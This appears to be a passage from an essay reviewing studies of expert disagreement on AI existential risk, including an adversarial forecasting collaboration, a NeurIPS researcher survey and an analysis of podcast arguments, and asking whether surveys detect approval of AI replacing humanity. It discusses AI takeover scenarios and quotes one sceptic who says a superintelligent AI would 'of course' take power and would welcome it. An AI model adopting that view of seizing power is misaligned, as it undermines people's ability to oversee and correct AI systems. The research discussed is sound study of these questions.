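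Rosenberg and colleagues also saw a difference in worldview that goes beyond AI. Sceptics distrusted arguments with many steps and assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a cleverer species has often been fatal to others. Each group thought the other was making the extraordinary claim. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, doubted that this was a matter of temperament. The commenter argued that anyone who predicts a break with history needs an explanation with several steps, whereas a sceptic can point to the past.

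### Did anybody measure values?

Every item on the project's list of questions is a forecast, so the project didn't measure values. Some items are about the level human well-being will reach, but none are about how much it matters or whether anything else could make up for losing it.

The scoring of cruxes had the same limit. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked each question by how much its answer would change a participant's probability of catastrophe. If a thought experiment convinced a participant that a world of machines without people would be wonderful, it would transform what they wanted governments to do, but it would score zero because their probability would not change. The method could therefore find Ben's crux but not Anna's.

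The organisers asked by what year AI would have "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future", with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, and three sceptics answered "never". The organisers note in a footnote that some participants did not necessarily see this as a bad outcome, but they don't report how many or from which group.

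One anonymous sceptic wrote that a vastly superintelligent AI would "of course" take power, and that in most situations they would be upset if it did not. They expected such an AI to have grown up on human data and to hold human values. Their acceptance of a takeover, which was close to endorsement, depended on the AI having those values. Hanson and the e/acc founders reason similarly. This person counted as an AI sceptic under the study's definition because they gave catastrophe a low probability, even though they expected machines to take over the world.

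Other sceptics clearly shared the worriers' values. One thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance, since both are "too damn high". If most sceptics shared those values, the disagreement was about facts. But the evidence that they did is a handful of remarks. The organisers had also recruited people for their probability estimates, so they had no reason to look for someone who thought extinction was likely but not bad.

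The study defines catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which the population stays below a million or the economy stays below a trillion dollars a year. The definition excludes a future in which all humans chose to become digital, even though no biological humans would remain. Most people would probably agree that a free choice makes a difference, but the exception still settles part of the argument about succession in advance. A panel of Open Philanthropy researchers decides the unclear cases.

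### Tools or agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed a broader group. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated nine statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and reported how well they knew various technical ideas.

The respondents' answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other group saw advanced AI as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself. These are factual disputes, and the respondents split quite evenly on some of them. For example, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 35% agreed that we can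 always turn AI systems off. Even so, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Field favours unfamiliarity with AI safety as the explanation. The least worried respondents knew the least about it, and 63% of all respondents had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Yudkowsky's strawberry example. (The abstract gives a contradictory figure, that only 21% had heard of it.) He concludes that better explanations of the basic concepts would help. They might, but people who are already worried about AI are also more likely to read about it, and a survey taken at one time can't show how much of the pattern comes from that.

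None of the survey's nine statements is about whether replacing humans would be acceptable. The closest is that some AIs, now or in the future, may be "moral patients", beings whose welfare we should care about. Overall, 57% of respondents agreed. Safety researchers agreed most strongly, averaging 4.29 out of 5, against 3.29 for academics and 3.21 for people in industry. There were at most ten safety researchers, so their average is unreliable. The result still counts against the view, which Page apparently held about Musk, that people fear AI because they have contempt for silicon-based minds.

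Field also asked when people should build AGI, with answers ranging from "never" to "as fast as possible". The question is about what respondents want, but someone might answer "as fast as possible" because they think AGI will be safe, or because they would be content even if it weren't.

### Counting arguments on a podcast

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) analyzes podcast conversations rather than survey answers. In the September 2026 version, the researchers used three language models to break down what Lex Fridman's guests said about AI, across 493 episodes, into conclusions and the premises behind them. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The researchers paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one and had the models identify the root of the disagreement.

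On average, 40.1% of the root disagreements were about causes, such as whether many good AIs could contain a bad one. Another 25.7% were about forecasts, and 19.0% were about present or past facts. Only 11.1% were about what is good or bad, fewer than the number of value premises in the arguments would suggest. Koçak and colleagues conclude that people who disagree about existential risk mostly disagree about how the world works. In arguments about AI companions and friendship, disputes about values made up about a third of the root disagreements, so the method can detect such disputes where they are common.

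This is the best evidence so far that speakers usually disagree about facts. It is weaker evidence on whether they also have unstated disagreements about values, because speakers left 42.5% of the value premises unstated. The models inferred these from what a speaker must have assumed for the argument to make sense. If a guest argues that AI won't kill everyone, the obvious assumption is that killing everyone would be bad, and a guest who privately wouldn't mind would probably be assigned the same premise. Hotz and Verdon have both been on Fridman's podcast, and their debates show how long it can take to find out what such a person assumes, even when an opponent asks. An average over more than 7,000 pairs would also hide a dispute that involved only two or three guests.

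Koçak and colleagues answer this objection partly by citing the Forecasting Research Institute's project. They say its participants argued directly with each other for months, which gave unstated values every chance to come out, and that the project still found no moral conflict. But the project's active phase lasted eight weeks, its questions were all forecasts, and at least one participant said they hoped a superintelligence would take power. The project never tested for moral conflict, so the two studies don't confirm each other on this point.

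### Questions that can't detect approval

Suppose Carla and Dev both expect AI to replace humans by 2100, but Carla is delighted and Dev is horrified. The table shows how Carla would answer some of these questions and who else would give each answer.

| Question | Carla's answer | Who would answer alike |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment (AI researchers, 2023) | High | Dev |
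| Chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 (Rosenberg and colleagues) | High, unless everyone chose to go digital | Dev |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force (Rosenberg and colleagues) | Early | Dev |
| Chances of futures from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (AI researchers, 2022) | Mostly "extremely good" | Someone who expects AI to cure diseases while people stay in charge |

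The first three questions ask how likely a given event is, so they can't separate people who welcome the event from people who fear it. The last asks how good the future will be, but not who will be in it. According to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, researchers gave an average of 24% to an extremely good future and 14% to an extremely bad one, but these averages don't show how much of the 24% went to futures with humans in them. Lumpenspace would have to reduce a two-part P(doom) to a single number in any of these surveys.

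A third wording has both faults. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the 2023 survey mentions a question about "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)". This wording has the same ambiguity as P(doom), and because it treats extinction as bad by definition, it can't be used to find out who disagrees.

### Has anyone asked directly?

No known survey from 2025 or 2026 asked researchers or the public whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity, though one may well exist. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says that ideas about letting AIs succeed humanity have "gradually gained momentum", but gives no figures. That may be true of essays and podcasts, but it doesn't show how many people agree with these ideas.

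*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes a questionnaire about AI replacing human workers that measures forecasts and preferences separately. One statement is that in 10 to 20 years human doctors will still be better than AI at managing medical treatment, and another is "I would still want a human doctor to manage my medical treatment". Respondents can therefore indicate that they expect AI to be better but would still want a human. A similar pair of questions about humanity as a whole would ask how likely it is that AI systems will have replaced humans by some date, and how good or bad that would be if the systems were conscious and flourishing, and if they were not.

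Probably few AI experts would welcome replacement, so a survey would need a large sample to measure how many do. If the share were 2%, a random group of 22 experts would have a 64% chance of including none of them, and a group of 111 would have an 11% chance. Measuring a 2% share to within about one percentage point takes around 750 randomly chosen people, all willing to answer honestly. The 2023 survey reached 2,778 AI researchers, so adding two questions to the next one would be enough.
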